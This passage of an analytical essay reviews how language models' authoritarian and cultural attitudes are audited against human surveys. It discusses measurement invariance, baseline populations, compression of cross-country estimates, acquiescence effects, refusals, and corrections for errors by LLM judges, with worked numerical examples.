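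Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė planned to check invariance using the CFI, but left it out of their scoring because the factor models did not reach reliable solutions for the shorter scales with samples of this size. Instead they compared loadings with a congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional. It averaged 0.86 on the engagement scale and 0.83 on the performance scale. To see how high the coefficient would be by chance, they shuffled the item labels at random 500 times, which gave averages of 0.76 for engagement and 0.37 for performance. On performance, all 30 models that gave a usable solution beat chance, so the match is real. On engagement, ten of the 37 models did no better than shuffled labels. On attitudes to change, the scale closest to a social attitude, only 16 of 37 beat chance.

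The simulated employees' answers were also too consistent. Different parts of a questionnaire should measure distinguishable things. By a standard criterion, a third of the pairs of parts failed this test in the human data, while an average of two thirds failed in the models' answers. The models tended to give a character one general tendency, such as being hardworking, and apply it to every question. An auditor could easily mistake this consistency for a sign of a good questionnaire, because it raises the usual measures of reliability. On an authority questionnaire, a model playing a conservative might endorse obedience, harsh punishment and old customs more uniformly than conservatives do, which would make the factor loadings too high.

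Translation also had a clear effect. With the same profiles, the average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points between the Lithuanian and English versions, compared with 0.05 between two repeats in the same language. People's answers might differ just as much between languages, but the study couldn't test this because all its respondents were Lithuanian. The result still matters for an auditor who asks a model questions in English and compares its answers with a survey in another language.

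### Many models as the respondents

An auditor can also treat each of a large number of models as one respondent. Loadings then describe how attitudes go together across models, which is closer to what factor analysis does with people. However, it is unclear what population the models represent. Several versions from one developer, or several models trained on the same public data, are related in ways that respondents in a random sample are not, and nobody has defined how many of each a fair sample should contain. The models may also differ mainly in their answering habits, as Meyer and colleagues found for personality. A factor analysis would then recover a tendency to agree, which the auditor might mistake for an attitude.

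Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used about a hundred models as test-takers to test whether questions keep their properties in translation. The questions were 250 maths problems in 11 languages and 400 general-knowledge questions in seven. All had right answers, so θ here stands for ability. The order of difficulty was moderately stable across languages, with agreement of 0.54 on the maths problems, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement on how sharply a problem separates strong models from weak ones, which corresponds to the loading, was only 0.19. If that held for attitude questionnaires, the comparison between languages would already fail at the metric level.

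They then tested for DIF in each language relative to English. The anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. On average, 48 percent of the non-anchor maths problems and 32 percent of the non-anchor knowledge questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. For the knowledge questions in Swahili, the figure was 69 percent. Across both tests, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty.

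Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability belongs to particular items rather than to whole languages. The finding about items is convincing, so an auditor can't assume that a translated questionnaire is equivalent to the original. The contrast with whole languages is less secure, because it results partly from the use of anchor items. Anything that makes all the anchor items harder in Swahili is counted as lower ability in Swahili, so a language-wide effect on the questions can't show up as differential item functioning (DIF). All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to translation.

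An advantage of this design over comparisons with people is that the same models take both versions. An auditor could assume that a model has the same attitude to authority in every language, and so attribute any shift, even a uniform one, to the translation. That assumption may be wrong, since a model could be more deferential in one language than in another, but it is definite and gives the auditor a fixed reference point for comparing the versions.

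### The case for tests made for AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Position* that, because of such problems, researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems and develop new ones. They compare the current practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot was dead.

They argue first that the makers of a test chose its items and checked its scoring on a particular human population, such as English-speaking adults, which a model does not come from. They also argue that the trait itself may be wrong for a model, because psychologists defined it by observing regularities in people, who have bodies and social lives. RWA is an obvious candidate for this second problem. It groups submission, aggression and conventionalism because they correlate in people, and no one knows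 whether they correlate in language models.

They also object that a human-like average is weak evidence of a human-like trait. On a personality scale from 1 to 5, human averages in one reference sample lie between 2.89 and 3.66. If the scale has equal numbers of items worded in each direction, a program that always chose the same option would also score near the middle once the reversed items were flipped. A model is therefore likely to resemble people on average even if it lacks the trait.

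The robot comparison is a good objection to inferring an authoritarian personality from a high RWA score. It is a weaker objection to reporting only that a model agreed with fewer pro-authority statements than Americans did, because models and people can both agree with a statement. A test built only for AI systems could rank models by their deference to authority but could not place any of them relative to the public, because without shared items there is no human mean to subtract. Sühr and colleagues don't give this drawback much weight.

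### A disputed gap between Black and white Americans

Researchers have already debated whether questions about authoritarianism mean the same thing to different groups of people. Many American surveys measure authoritarianism by asking which of two qualities matters more in a child, for example obedience or self-reliance. African Americans score far higher on this scale than white Americans. Pérez and Hetherington (2014), in *Authoritarianism in Black and White*, argue that the gap is largely a product of the measurement.

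Pérez and Hetherington argue that the child-rearing scale depends on a metaphor, in which wanting children to conform stands for wanting conformity from people lower down in society. That may hold for members of a dominant group, who can identify with the parent both at home and in society. For a racial minority, authority at home doesn't correspond to authority in society, so a preference for obedient children need not imply anything about politics. A factor analysis showed that the items worked differently for Black and white respondents. Scores also correlated with related attitudes among white respondents but rarely among Black respondents, and in an experiment on illegal immigration, the same scores were associated with different patterns of intolerance in the two groups.

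Critics have answered each step of this argument. The correlations among Black respondents were weaker, but the significant ones had the same sign as those among white respondents. Black respondents' scores also cluster near the top of the scale, which lowers any correlation, as Pérez and Hetherington acknowledge. Studies using the F-scale and RWA scales, which don't rely on the metaphor of the parent, have also found a racial gap.

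The factor analysis showed only that the items differ. Whether "largely" is right depends on outside evidence, which is still disputed after decades of research on both groups and is far scarcer for language models. If the comparison of authority to a parent fails for people who have raised children under an authority they distrust, there is even less reason to assume it works for a system that has never been a parent or a child. Items about child-rearing are therefore doubtful anchors, although they appear in almost every questionnaire on authority.

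### Whether researchers demand invariance too often

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, dispute that a failed invariance test should stop a comparison. They argue that such failures often come from the arithmetic of the response scale rather than from people misunderstanding the questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers with a mean of m can't have a variance above (m − 1)(5 − m). The limit is about 4.0 for a mean of 3.1, but 1.1 for a mean of 1.3. Two groups with very different means can therefore differ in their pattern of variation even if everyone in both understands the items identically.

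This objection applies to language models, many of which reject authoritarian statements so consistently that their answers fall at the end of the scale. An invariance test would probably fail for them just because their answers are so far from people's. A factor model made for ordered options can allow for some of the crowding at the end of the scale, but it can't recover differences between respondents who all chose the lowest option.

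Welzel and colleagues also regard a social-values score as more like a price index, which its components define, than a temperature, which causes the readings. They would judge the score by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of these arguments are conceptually or statistically wrong. Their strongest point is that checking a score against related constructs already assumes that the score is comparable across groups, so it cannot replace a test of invariance. They also give two examples in which ignoring violations of invariance substantially distorts the conclusions. In a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and his co-authors repeat that differences in means produce the failures, and they therefore consider the standard tests inconclusive.

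Both sides can be right on the narrow question. A test can fail even when people understood the items the same way, and two groups can have different zero points even when scores correlate strongly with other measures.

In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt compared two ways of scoring answers on trust from 546,954 people in 39 European countries. Countries' simple averages were practically indistinguishable from scores based on a factor model that allows for small departures from invariance. This should reassure anyone who worries that a few odd items will distort a comparison. It does not address the shift derived above, which would move the simple average and the factor score together.

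Some psychometricians reject the requirement. They argue that an average difference is well defined even when the difference varies across items, just as a drug has an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. Dropping the items that don't match the rest, or letting their intercepts differ, changes the questionnaire that experts put together to cover the subject. For instance, if a model is unusually mild about punishment, and punishment is part of authoritarianism, an auditor who removes those items as "biased" leaves out part of the difference the audit was meant to measure. On this view, the median rule, the hand-picked anchors and the plain average are different definitions of the difference, and no statistical result can show which is the true one.

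The argument supports reporting the plain average over a questionnaire fixed in advance, with the disagreement between its items as an extra source of uncertainty. An auditor who treats the items as a sample already includes that disagreement in the offset's standard error. A shift common to all the items would not change the standard error, because it causes no disagreement between them.

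## How the choice of population changes the offset

Even when a model's offset is a plain average over a fixed questionnaire, it depends on which population's mean the auditor subtracts. In a 2021 survey of eight countries by the polling firm Morning Consult, the mean total on 20 RWA items was 83.0 for Germans and 94.3 for Americans. A model with a total of 88 would therefore have an offset of +0.25 per item against Germans and about −0.3 against Americans. An auditor could call the same answers authoritarian or mild, depending on which country's mean they used.

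### One model, many offsets

A model has a separate offset for each population it is compared with. The difference between two of these offsets is just the difference between the two populations' scores, because the model's own score cancels out. Changing the population therefore shifts every model's offset by the same amount and leaves the differences between models unchanged. It also changes the item-specific error, because countries differ in which statements they endorse most, but it doesn't change the noise.

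The population also depends on who answered the survey within a country. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* reports that authority scores rise with age, with a standardized effect of 0.23 in an American sample and 0.17 in a British one. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, an American sample whose average age was one standard deviation below the public's would have a mean score about 0.18 points lower. Every model compared with that sample would look about 0.18 points more authoritarian than it would compared with the full public.

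Some studies measure which population a model most resembles. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave moral and social questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of people in both countries. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. An earlier paper, *Which humans?* (2023), found that models resembled people less as cultural distance from Western societies increased (a correlation of −0.70).

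However, the distance between a model's score and a population's mean doesn't show which of the two is higher. If the American mean were 3.0 and the Chinese mean 4.0, a model scoring 1.5 would be closer to Americans but far milder than either public. Such comparisons also assume that the human means share one scale. This is doubtful for the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, because its five-factor model failed in a 27-country study that *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reviews.

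### Own answer, estimate and persona

Researchers running cross-national studies give models three different tasks and don't always distinguish them. They can ask for the model's own answer ("Do children need to learn respect for authority?"), an estimate ("How would the average Nigerian answer?"), or an answer in a persona ("You are a Nigerian. Do children need to learn respect for authority?").

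When a model gives its own answer, no value is correct, so the offset measures how far its position is from the population's average. If the model is instead asked to estimate a country's average answer, the survey mean is the correct value, apart from sampling error. A model that knew every country well would have an offset of zero for every estimate, but its own answer is a single value and can't match countries whose means differ. Personas are harder to score because one simulated Nigerian may reasonably differ from the Nigerian average. The researcher therefore has to simulate many Nigerians and check their spread as well as their mean.

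The same model can have offsets of opposite sign on two of these tasks. Suppose Model A's own answers average 2.3, the public mean is 3.1, and the model estimates that the public would average 3.5. Its own answers are 0.8 points less pro-authority than the public's, but its estimate of the public is 0.4 points too pro-authority.

Published results fit this pattern. Kirgis found that most models' own answers give authority less weight than Americans do. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari instead asked GPT models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral questionnaire, and compared the estimates with answers from 90,802 people. Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026) reports that the models tended to overestimate authority and care in Western nations, and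 to underestimate equality and purity in most nations. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, but they don't contradict each other, because overestimating how much Americans value authority isn't evidence that a model's own answers give it more weight.

Zewail and her co-authors also measured the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared gaps) between the estimates for a country and its survey results on all six moral values. The distance was largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, but it doesn't distinguish overestimates of authority from underestimates. They mainly tested GPT-4o and its predecessors, with some tests of Llama and Gemini, so the sizes of these errors may not apply to current systems.

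### Constant offset and compression

An overestimate in Western countries could mean that the model places every country too high. It could also mean that the model makes countries too alike, pulling the low ones up and the high ones down. The second error is compression. Its usual measure is a ratio for each item:

compression ratio = standard deviation of the model's estimates across countries / standard deviation of the human means across countries

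A ratio of 1 means the model's estimates differ between countries as much as the human means do, and a ratio below 1 means they differ less. The table gives estimates from two invented models for two invented countries on a five-point authority item, with the gaps in brackets.

| | Permissive country | Strict country | Average gap | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 2.4 | 3.8 | | |
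| Model C's estimate | 2.9 (+0.5) | 4.3 (+0.5) | +0.5 | 1.00 |
| Model D's estimate | 2.8 (+0.4) | 3.4 (−0.4) | 0 | 0.43 |

Model C has a constant offset, so subtracting 0.5 would correct it everywhere. Model D's offset changes sign between the two countries, so a researcher who tested it only in the permissive country would conclude that it exaggerates support for authority, and one who averaged over both would find no error.

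Both errors fit into one equation. Let μₚ be the human mean in country p, μ̄ the average of those means, a the model's average gap, and k the number of points by which its estimate rises when the human mean rises by one. Then

gap in country p = a − (1 − k)(μₚ − μ̄)

Model C has an a of 0.5 and a k of 1, while Model D has an a of 0 and a k of 0.43. With more than two countries, the estimates scatter around this line, and k is then the compression ratio multiplied by the correlation between the estimates and the human means. A model whose estimates varied as widely as the human means, but at random, would have a compression ratio of 1 and a k of about zero, so an audit needs to report the correlation alongside the compression ratio.

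A model's own answer, given once in one language, doesn't vary by country, so k is zero and the offset must fall as the public becomes stricter. This fall follows from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence of whether the model understands other cultures.

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) had open models answer a moral questionnaire as people from 19 countries and found what looks like one example of each error. Llama 3.1 8B barely distinguished the countries on authority and loyalty, where the human means differed most. Mistral 7B varied more between countries, but its answers as a whole were shifted away from the human answers.

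Much of Mistral's wider spread may be noise. Münker collected 50 answers for each combination of model and country, and Mistral's differences between countries were significant on only two of the 36 items, compared with 21 for Llama. Noise raises a compression ratio without making the model any better at distinguishing between countries.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) measured these errors separately in larger models. Their human data came from 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviours with one of ten situations, such as arguing at a party. Four models estimated the average rating in each society, five times per scenario.

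Four measures compare the estimates with the survey. Compression is the ratio defined above, averaged over scenarios. Pattern is the correlation across societies between estimates and survey means, also averaged over scenarios. Error is the average absolute gap within a society, and the offset is the average signed gap. A negative offset here means that the model overestimates how strict people are.

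Survey means contain sampling error, with a median of only 54 ratings behind each, and this distorts the first two measures. Eriksson and colleagues corrected for it by splitting each society's respondents into two halves. If h is the correlation across societies between the two sets of half-sample means, the reliability of the full-sample means is

2h/(1 + h)

An h of 0.68, for example, gives a reliability of 0.81. On average, sampling noise made up about a fifth of the variance in survey means between societies, so even perfect estimates would have correlated only about 0.90 with those means. A similar calculation on repeated answers gave the reliability of each model's estimates. The corrected correlation is the observed correlation divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

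For compression, the survey's variance was replaced with the covariance between the two halves. Sampling errors in the two halves are independent, so they add nothing to the covariance on average.

| Model | Compression | Compression, corrected | Pattern | Pattern, corrected | Error | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.87 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.93 | −0.64 |
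| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.85 | −0.44 |

All four models understated the differences between societies by about half and were poor at identifying which societies were stricter. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest offset and error but the weakest pattern, so the ranking of the models depends on the measure.

The corrected compression figures are probably still too high, because the correction removes noise from the survey's side of the ratio but not from the model's. GPT-5.4's estimates had a reliability of 0.59, so about 41 percent of their variance between societies was noise. Removing this noise as well would lower the model's ratio from 0.47 to roughly 0.36.

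With these numbers, the offset can change sign. Suppose the human means for a scenario have a standard deviation of 0.6 across societies, which is about typical here, and k is 0.2. With Claude's average offset of −0.19, the gap would be about −0.67 in a society one standard deviation more permissive than average and +0.29 in a society one standard deviation stricter. GPT-5.4's gap would be negative in both because its average offset is larger.

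Within a single society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios 1.33 to 1.58 times as widely as people did, so a habit of choosing middle answers can't explain the compression. The models' estimates also correlated 0.83 to 0.87 with that society's survey means, so a study of one country would have made their estimates look accurate.

Accuracy also varied by behaviour. Across societies, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing but only 0.07 for talking. None of the 15 behaviours was chosen to measure attitudes to authority, so an auditor would have to measure compression again on authority items.

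In 16 societies, asking in the local language closed between 22 and 69 percent of the distance to a compression ratio of 1. But some of the added variation may come from the languages themselves. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the surveyed differences between them in either English or Arabic.

The models also rated the scenarios with no society named, and these default answers resembled their estimates for Americans more than Americans' actual ratings. Three of the four models came closest to their own estimates for the United States, and Claude came closest to its estimates for Australia. When Eriksson and colleagues ranked the 90 societies by how close their actual ratings were to these default answers, Americans came between 4th and 24th.

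The human sample is a weakness, especially for the offset. It was not nationally representative. In the average society, 70 percent of respondents were students, and the mean age was 28. Eriksson and colleagues found that the students' means correlated 0.98 with those of the full sample, but students made up most of that sample. A correlation also can't rule out that older people are stricter by a constant amount everywhere. If they are, the models' negative offsets would be smaller when measured against the general public.

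### Social order in the languages of the surveys

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, studied a model's own answers instead of its estimates. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, to rate how justifiable 13 actions are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They used the original wording of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study in each survey language, asked each question ten times, and weighted the languages by their share of a country's interviews.

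This design causes some compression. All interviews in Argentina, Mexico and ten other places in the data were in Spanish, so these places share one set of model answers. Any difference between the model's offsets in those places comes entirely from how people answered.

Vicario and colleagues grouped the actions by how the gaps varied across countries. One group, which they call public and social order, contains the death penalty, suicide and prostitution. Outside the West, the model consistently rated these actions more acceptable than the local public did. In Western countries, the gaps went in both directions.

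Accepting the death penalty would normally count towards authority on an authority scale, while accepting suicide or prostitution would count against it as a break with convention. If a model rated all three actions one point more acceptable than the public did, its average gap in acceptance would be +1. Scored for authority, the gaps would be +1, −1 and −1, for an average offset of −0.33. An auditor would therefore need the three gaps separately to judge whether the model leans away from order.

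Vicario and colleagues call the shift outside the West systematic in their results, but write in their discussion that the model shows no strong or systematic distortion along cultural lines. The meaning of the sign also varies by topic, since a negative deviation means the model is stricter on bribery but more lenient on the death penalty.

The other groups show that compression depends on the subject. The model condemned bribery, tax cheating and similar acts almost equally in every language. On homosexuality, abortion and divorce, its answers clustered around Western values. On political violence, however, its answers differed more between countries than people's did and were generally more permissive.

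### Significant differences without a size or direction

*Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) used the third task. Six models answered 15 World Values Survey questions as people of a stated age, sex, class, education and country. The questions concerned the economy, wellbeing and democracy, not authority. Ivetta and colleagues pooled Argentina, China, the United Kingdom and the United States, then tested whether each model's average answer to each question differed from the human average. The difference was significant for 94.4 percent of the 90 combinations of model and question.

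Many of those gaps could still be small, because the survey aims for at least 1,000 people per country, or about 4,000 in all. If the models had given as many answers, and answers on a ten-point question had a standard deviation of 2.5, the test would flag a gap smaller than 0.2 points.

The percentage doesn't show the direction of the gaps either. The 85 significant gaps could all have the same sign, or be split almost evenly between positive and negative and average zero. Pooling the countries can also hide errors that cancel out, like Model D's.

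In a second analysis in the same paper, which gives more information about the size of the gaps, Ivetta and colleagues drew random people from the survey and checked whether their average was closer to the population mean than the model's was. A single person came closer in 47.5 percent of cases, two people in 60.8 percent, and 128 people in 97.6 percent. If human answers were normally distributed and every gap were equally large, the 47.5 percent figure would imply a gap of about 0.64 standard deviations, and 16 people would come closer than the model 99 percent of the time. They did so only about 86 percent of the time, so some gaps must have been much smaller than others, even though nearly all were significant.

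## What audits of authoritarian attitudes have found

Much of the apparent conflict between two audits of authoritarianism in language models comes from their different baselines. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos compared models with people and found that the models scored roughly half as high on right-wing authoritarianism (RWA). Einwiller and colleagues compared models with an ideal respondent who never sides with authority, and found substantial agreement with authoritarian statements in all 17 models they tested.

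### Half the human average and zero agreement

Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos take their figure of roughly half the human score from a study by the Neuropolitics Lab at the University of Edinburgh, which used their software. The team gave GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok a 22-item RWA scale, one item per query, with answers from 1 to 7, and compared the average scores with those of a human sample from across the political spectrum. The figure applies to neutral prompts, one of which told the model that it had no particular political bias.

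"Half" is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1. Suppose humans averaged 3.5 and the models 1.75. Scoring the same answers from 0 to 6 would change the averages to 2.5 and 0.75, putting the models at 30 percent of the human level. The offset is −1.75 under either scoring, so it describes the result better than a ratio does.

A model with an average of 1.75 can still side with authority on up to about 19 percent of the items. This maximum occurs when its answers, after flipping, are 5 (slight agreement) on a share q of the items and 1 on the rest, which gives 1 + 4q = 1.75. Stronger agreement or milder disagreement would raise the average, so q would have to be smaller.

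Several of the models in *AuAu* are below that limit. Five of its questionnaires divide authoritarianism into aggression, submission and conventionalism. Averaged over these three components, Gemini 3 Flash gave authoritarian answers 9 percent of the time when it had to pick an option, GPT-5 mini 16 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 17 percent. The two audits are compatible for models like these, because all three could score half the human average on RWA and still fail a test whose standard is zero.

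The reference point can't explain every result. EuroLLM 9B, a small European model, gave authoritarian answers 44 percent of the time, so its average on a scale from 1 to 7 was at least about 2.8, or 80 percent of the assumed human average. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos tested three leading commercial systems, whereas Einwiller's team also included small open models, some of which do seem to agree with authoritarian statements more often.

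It remains unclear whether 17 percent, or even 44 percent, is high compared with the public. Einwiller and colleagues don't calculate the rate for people, so their figures don't measure how far a model is from the human mean.

### Four ways of asking

The 15 questionnaires in *AuAu* contain 354 usable items, many of which measure something other than RWA, such as dogmatism, rigid habits, a belief that the world is dangerous, or a wish for collective security. Agreeing that "Our society needs to be made safer for ordinary people" counts as authoritarian, and so does saying that you regularly check that the stove is off. A person could easily agree with both without particularly liking authority, so zero agreement is a very strict standard for the benchmark as a whole.

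Each model answered every item ten times by choosing an option and ten times in free text. It also chose among five courses of action in 120 short vignettes. In one, looting breaks out after a natural disaster and the mayor proposes mandatory jail sentences. The options range from strictly enforcing the decree to rejecting punishment altogether. The two harshest count as authoritarian, although the milder of them spares people who stole to survive.

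The last test used 1,000 realistic requests on political issues, such as writing a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics. None specified a viewpoint. A language model then classified each reply by whether it expressed aggression, submission or conventionalism without enough criticism.

The table gives the average percentage of authoritarian answers across 14 models. It leaves out three intermediate versions of Olmo 3, an open model released at several stages of training. The questionnaire columns cover the five questionnaires that separate the three attitudes.

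| | Choosing an option | Free-text answer | Vignette | Realistic request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 30 | 7 | 44 | 0.5 |
| Submission | 25 | 18 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Conventionalism | 34 | 30 | 21 | 0.2 |
| Choosing at random | 45 | n/a | 40 | n/a |

The ranking of the three attitudes by frequency changes with the method. Aggression is the rarest in free text and by far the most common in the vignettes. YandexGPT 5 Lite, a small Russian model, shows the most extreme pattern. Its aggression rate was 54 percent when it chose an option, zero in free text, 52 percent in the vignettes and zero in realistic replies. Noise can't explain this pattern, since the 95 percent intervals are 48 to 55 percent for the chosen options and 0 to 5 percent for free text.

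Einwiller and colleagues suggest that developers trained models to avoid aggressive statements, but that the vignettes were too unlike the training examples for this to help. Part of the explanation may be simpler: many people favor moderate punishment for looters, so models will sometimes choose an option that expresses this view even when they would reject a statement endorsing crushing evil. The team would need to know what people choose in the same vignettes to tell which explanation is right.

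Rates may also be low for realistic requests partly because these offer fewer openings for an authoritarian opinion. To check, Einwiller's team compared 115 requests on riskier topics, such as corporal punishment, with the other 885. Some models had higher rates on the riskier topics, but the team found no robust trend. The untuned version of Olmo 3 already had a low rate on realistic requests, so later training to follow instructions doesn't seem to be the main reason either.

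Grok 4.1 Fast from the United States, EuroLLM from Europe and GigaChat from Russia had unusually high rates. Einwiller and colleagues conclude that a model's origin doesn't predict how authoritarian it is, but Buyl and colleagues, whom they cite, found more authoritarian opinions in models from authoritarian countries. The benchmark is weak evidence against Buyl and colleagues' finding because it includes only two Chinese and four Russian models, whose overall free-text rates range from 15 to 79 percent. With so few models and so much variation, a moderate difference between countries could easily go unnoticed.

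### Signs of a habit of agreeing

Einwiller and colleagues tested the questionnaires themselves by treating each run of each model as a respondent, which gave them 170 rows of answers. The customary minimum for internal consistency is 0.70. When the models chose options, it was 0.95 on a dogmatism scale, 0.31 on a 12-item RWA scale, and slightly below zero on the six-item scale by Bizumic and Duckitt.

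Einwiller and colleagues attribute some of the weak results to the complexity of questionnaires with several factors. Whether items are reverse-keyed may matter more. The four questionnaires they list as having no reverse-keyed items all had a consistency of at least 0.84, while seven of the 11 with reverse-keyed items fell below 0.70. A habit of agreeing would produce this pattern, because it makes answers look consistent when all items are keyed in the same direction and inconsistent when some are reversed.

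Two questionnaires on belief in a dangerous world allow a more direct comparison. They contain nearly the same ten statements, half describing the world as dangerous and half as safe. The published description lists no reverse-keyed items for one questionnaire, which had a consistency of 0.89. The other has five, and its consistency was −0.20. Einwiller and colleagues call the contrast surprising.

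The contrast makes sense if the researchers scored the two questionnaires as described. The runs that agreed more with "the world is dangerous" also agreed more with "the world is safe", so the answers varied mainly in how readily the models agreed with any statement. The evidence isn't conclusive, because only one questionnaire offered a neutral option, but it matches what Meyer and colleagues found when they gave models a personality test.

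Some of the published scoring keys also look reversed. On a 41-item German questionnaire, agreeing that children should have a say in family decisions counts as authoritarian, as does agreeing that women still have fewer rights than men and that this must change. At least nine keys on that questionnaire look wrong, as do three of the 30 on the longest RWA scale. The printed tables may contain errors that were not in the actual scoring.

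If the scoring used those keys and didn't flip the five statements that the world is safe, someone who rejected authority on every item would have a rate of about 5 percent across the 15 questionnaires instead of zero. That wouldn't explain rates of 20 or 40 percent, but it would matter for the least authoritarian models and for the claim that every model departs from zero. The keys for the five questionnaires in the table above look right.

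The factor structure was weak too. Einwiller's team tested how well the models' answers fitted the structure that each questionnaire should have in people. For chosen options, the root mean square error of approximation ranged from 0.11 to 0.26 (it should be below 0.05), and the comparative fit index ranged from 0.27 to 0.91 (it should be above 0.95). Free-text answers fitted better, but no questionnaire met either standard. Even a good fit would have been hard to interpret, because the 170 rows came from only 17 models, four of them versions of the same one.

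### Order, repeats and refusals

Einwiller and colleagues also reversed the order of the answer options. When models chose an option, their average rates in the two orders correlated at 0.93, so the ranking of the models hardly changed. The average rate rose by 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −6 to +13. They conclude that order has no significant effect, but the interval includes effects as large as the difference between many of the models, and an average over models would hide shifts in opposite directions. When models answered in free text, the correlation was only 0.73.

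Answers varied much more across repeated runs in some models than in others. When choosing an option, Gemini 3 Flash gave its most common answer to an item in 95 percent of runs, compared with 80 percent for GPT-5 mini and 50 percent for EuroLLM. Gemini's figure fell to 73 percent in free text, though some of that drop may come from the judges, since they rated each reply anew.

Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos report much steadier answers, with standard deviations between runs often below 0.1 on the seven-point scale, and conclude that extensive repetition isn't necessary. If their figure describes the average over a whole questionnaire, single answers could still vary much more. Half a point of independent noise in each answer would shrink to 0.11 in an average over 22 items, so an auditor looking for item-specific error would still need the repeats.

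Refusals were concentrated in particular questionnaires. On a German questionnaire about right-wing extremism, which includes statements that excuse National Socialism or insult Jews, Qwen3 30B declined to choose an option for 89 percent of the items and DeepSeek V3.2 for 62 percent. The refused items are probably the ones the models would have rejected most firmly. Suppose a model refuses 62 percent of the items and gives authoritarian answers to 10 percent of the rest. Its rate of authoritarian answers is 10 percent if the auditor drops the refusals, but 3.8 percent if the auditor counts them as not authoritarian.

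Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 72 percent of the items on a different questionnaire, made up of personal statements such as "I like to meet new people." These refusals are weak evidence of its stance on authority, since the model may have refused only because it has no social life to describe.

### Correcting for what the judges miss

The free-text rates depend on a large correction. Einwiller and colleagues rated 200 replies by hand and compared the results with those of their three judges. When all three judges had to agree, they recognised only 38 percent of the authoritarian replies (the true-positive rate) and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the others (the false-positive rate). If p is the true share of authoritarian replies, the expected share that the judges flag is

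flagged share = 0.38p + 0.03(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (flagged share − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03)

If the judges flag 10 percent of a model's replies, the estimated share of authoritarian replies is 0.07/0.35, or 20 percent. If 20 of 100 replies were authoritarian, the judges would on average catch 7.6 of them and wrongly flag 2.4 of the other 80, for a total of 10 flags.

The correction can recover the rate, but it can't identify the 12 or so authoritarian replies that the judges missed, so an auditor can't use it to find out which questions produced them.

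The correction also magnifies errors. Each extra percentage point in the flagged share adds almost three points to the estimate. EuroLLM's corrected rate of 52 percent corresponds to a flagged share of about 21 percent. If the judges actually flagged 30 percent of authoritarian replies instead of 38, the estimate would be about 67 percent. The published interval for EuroLLM runs from 33 to 100 percent because Einwiller's team included the uncertainty about the judges' accuracy.

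The interval doesn't cover differences in how well the judges handle each model, because Einwiller and colleagues use the same two error rates for all of them. Suppose one model never endorses authority, but the judges flag 6 percent of its replies because it presents both sides at length. The correction would give it a rate of 9 percent. Collecting more replies would not remove this error. The auditor would have to rate enough of that model's replies by hand to estimate the judges' error rates for that model.

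For the realistic requests, the team used one judge, which they had further trained on their own ratings. It caught 58 percent of authoritarian replies, with a false-positive rate that rounds to zero. Authoritarian replies are so rare here that this rounding can change the corrected rate considerably. If the judge flagged 0.6 percent of replies, the corrected rate would be 1.0 percent with a false-positive rate of exactly zero, but 0.3 percent with a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent.

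People also found these replies hard to rate. In a pilot, agreement between two of the researchers ranged from 0.23 to 0.37 across attitudes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They discussed the disagreements, revised their instructions and raised the threshold for calling a reply authoritarian. The low rates on realistic requests therefore partly reflect that higher threshold.

### English and Mandarin

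Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, gave eight models 30 statements from the F-scale, the 1950 measure that preceded RWA. The models rated each statement from 1 to 6, three times at temperature zero, in English and Mandarin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest English average, 1.89, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 2.03.

Claude's offset on the original F-scale is −1.61 from the middle of the scale (3.5) and −1.95 from a human average from the 1950s (3.84). Both comparisons suggest that Claude rejects the scale's statements. But agreement always counts as authoritarian on this scale, so neither comparison can separate rejection of what the statements say from a general reluctance to agree.

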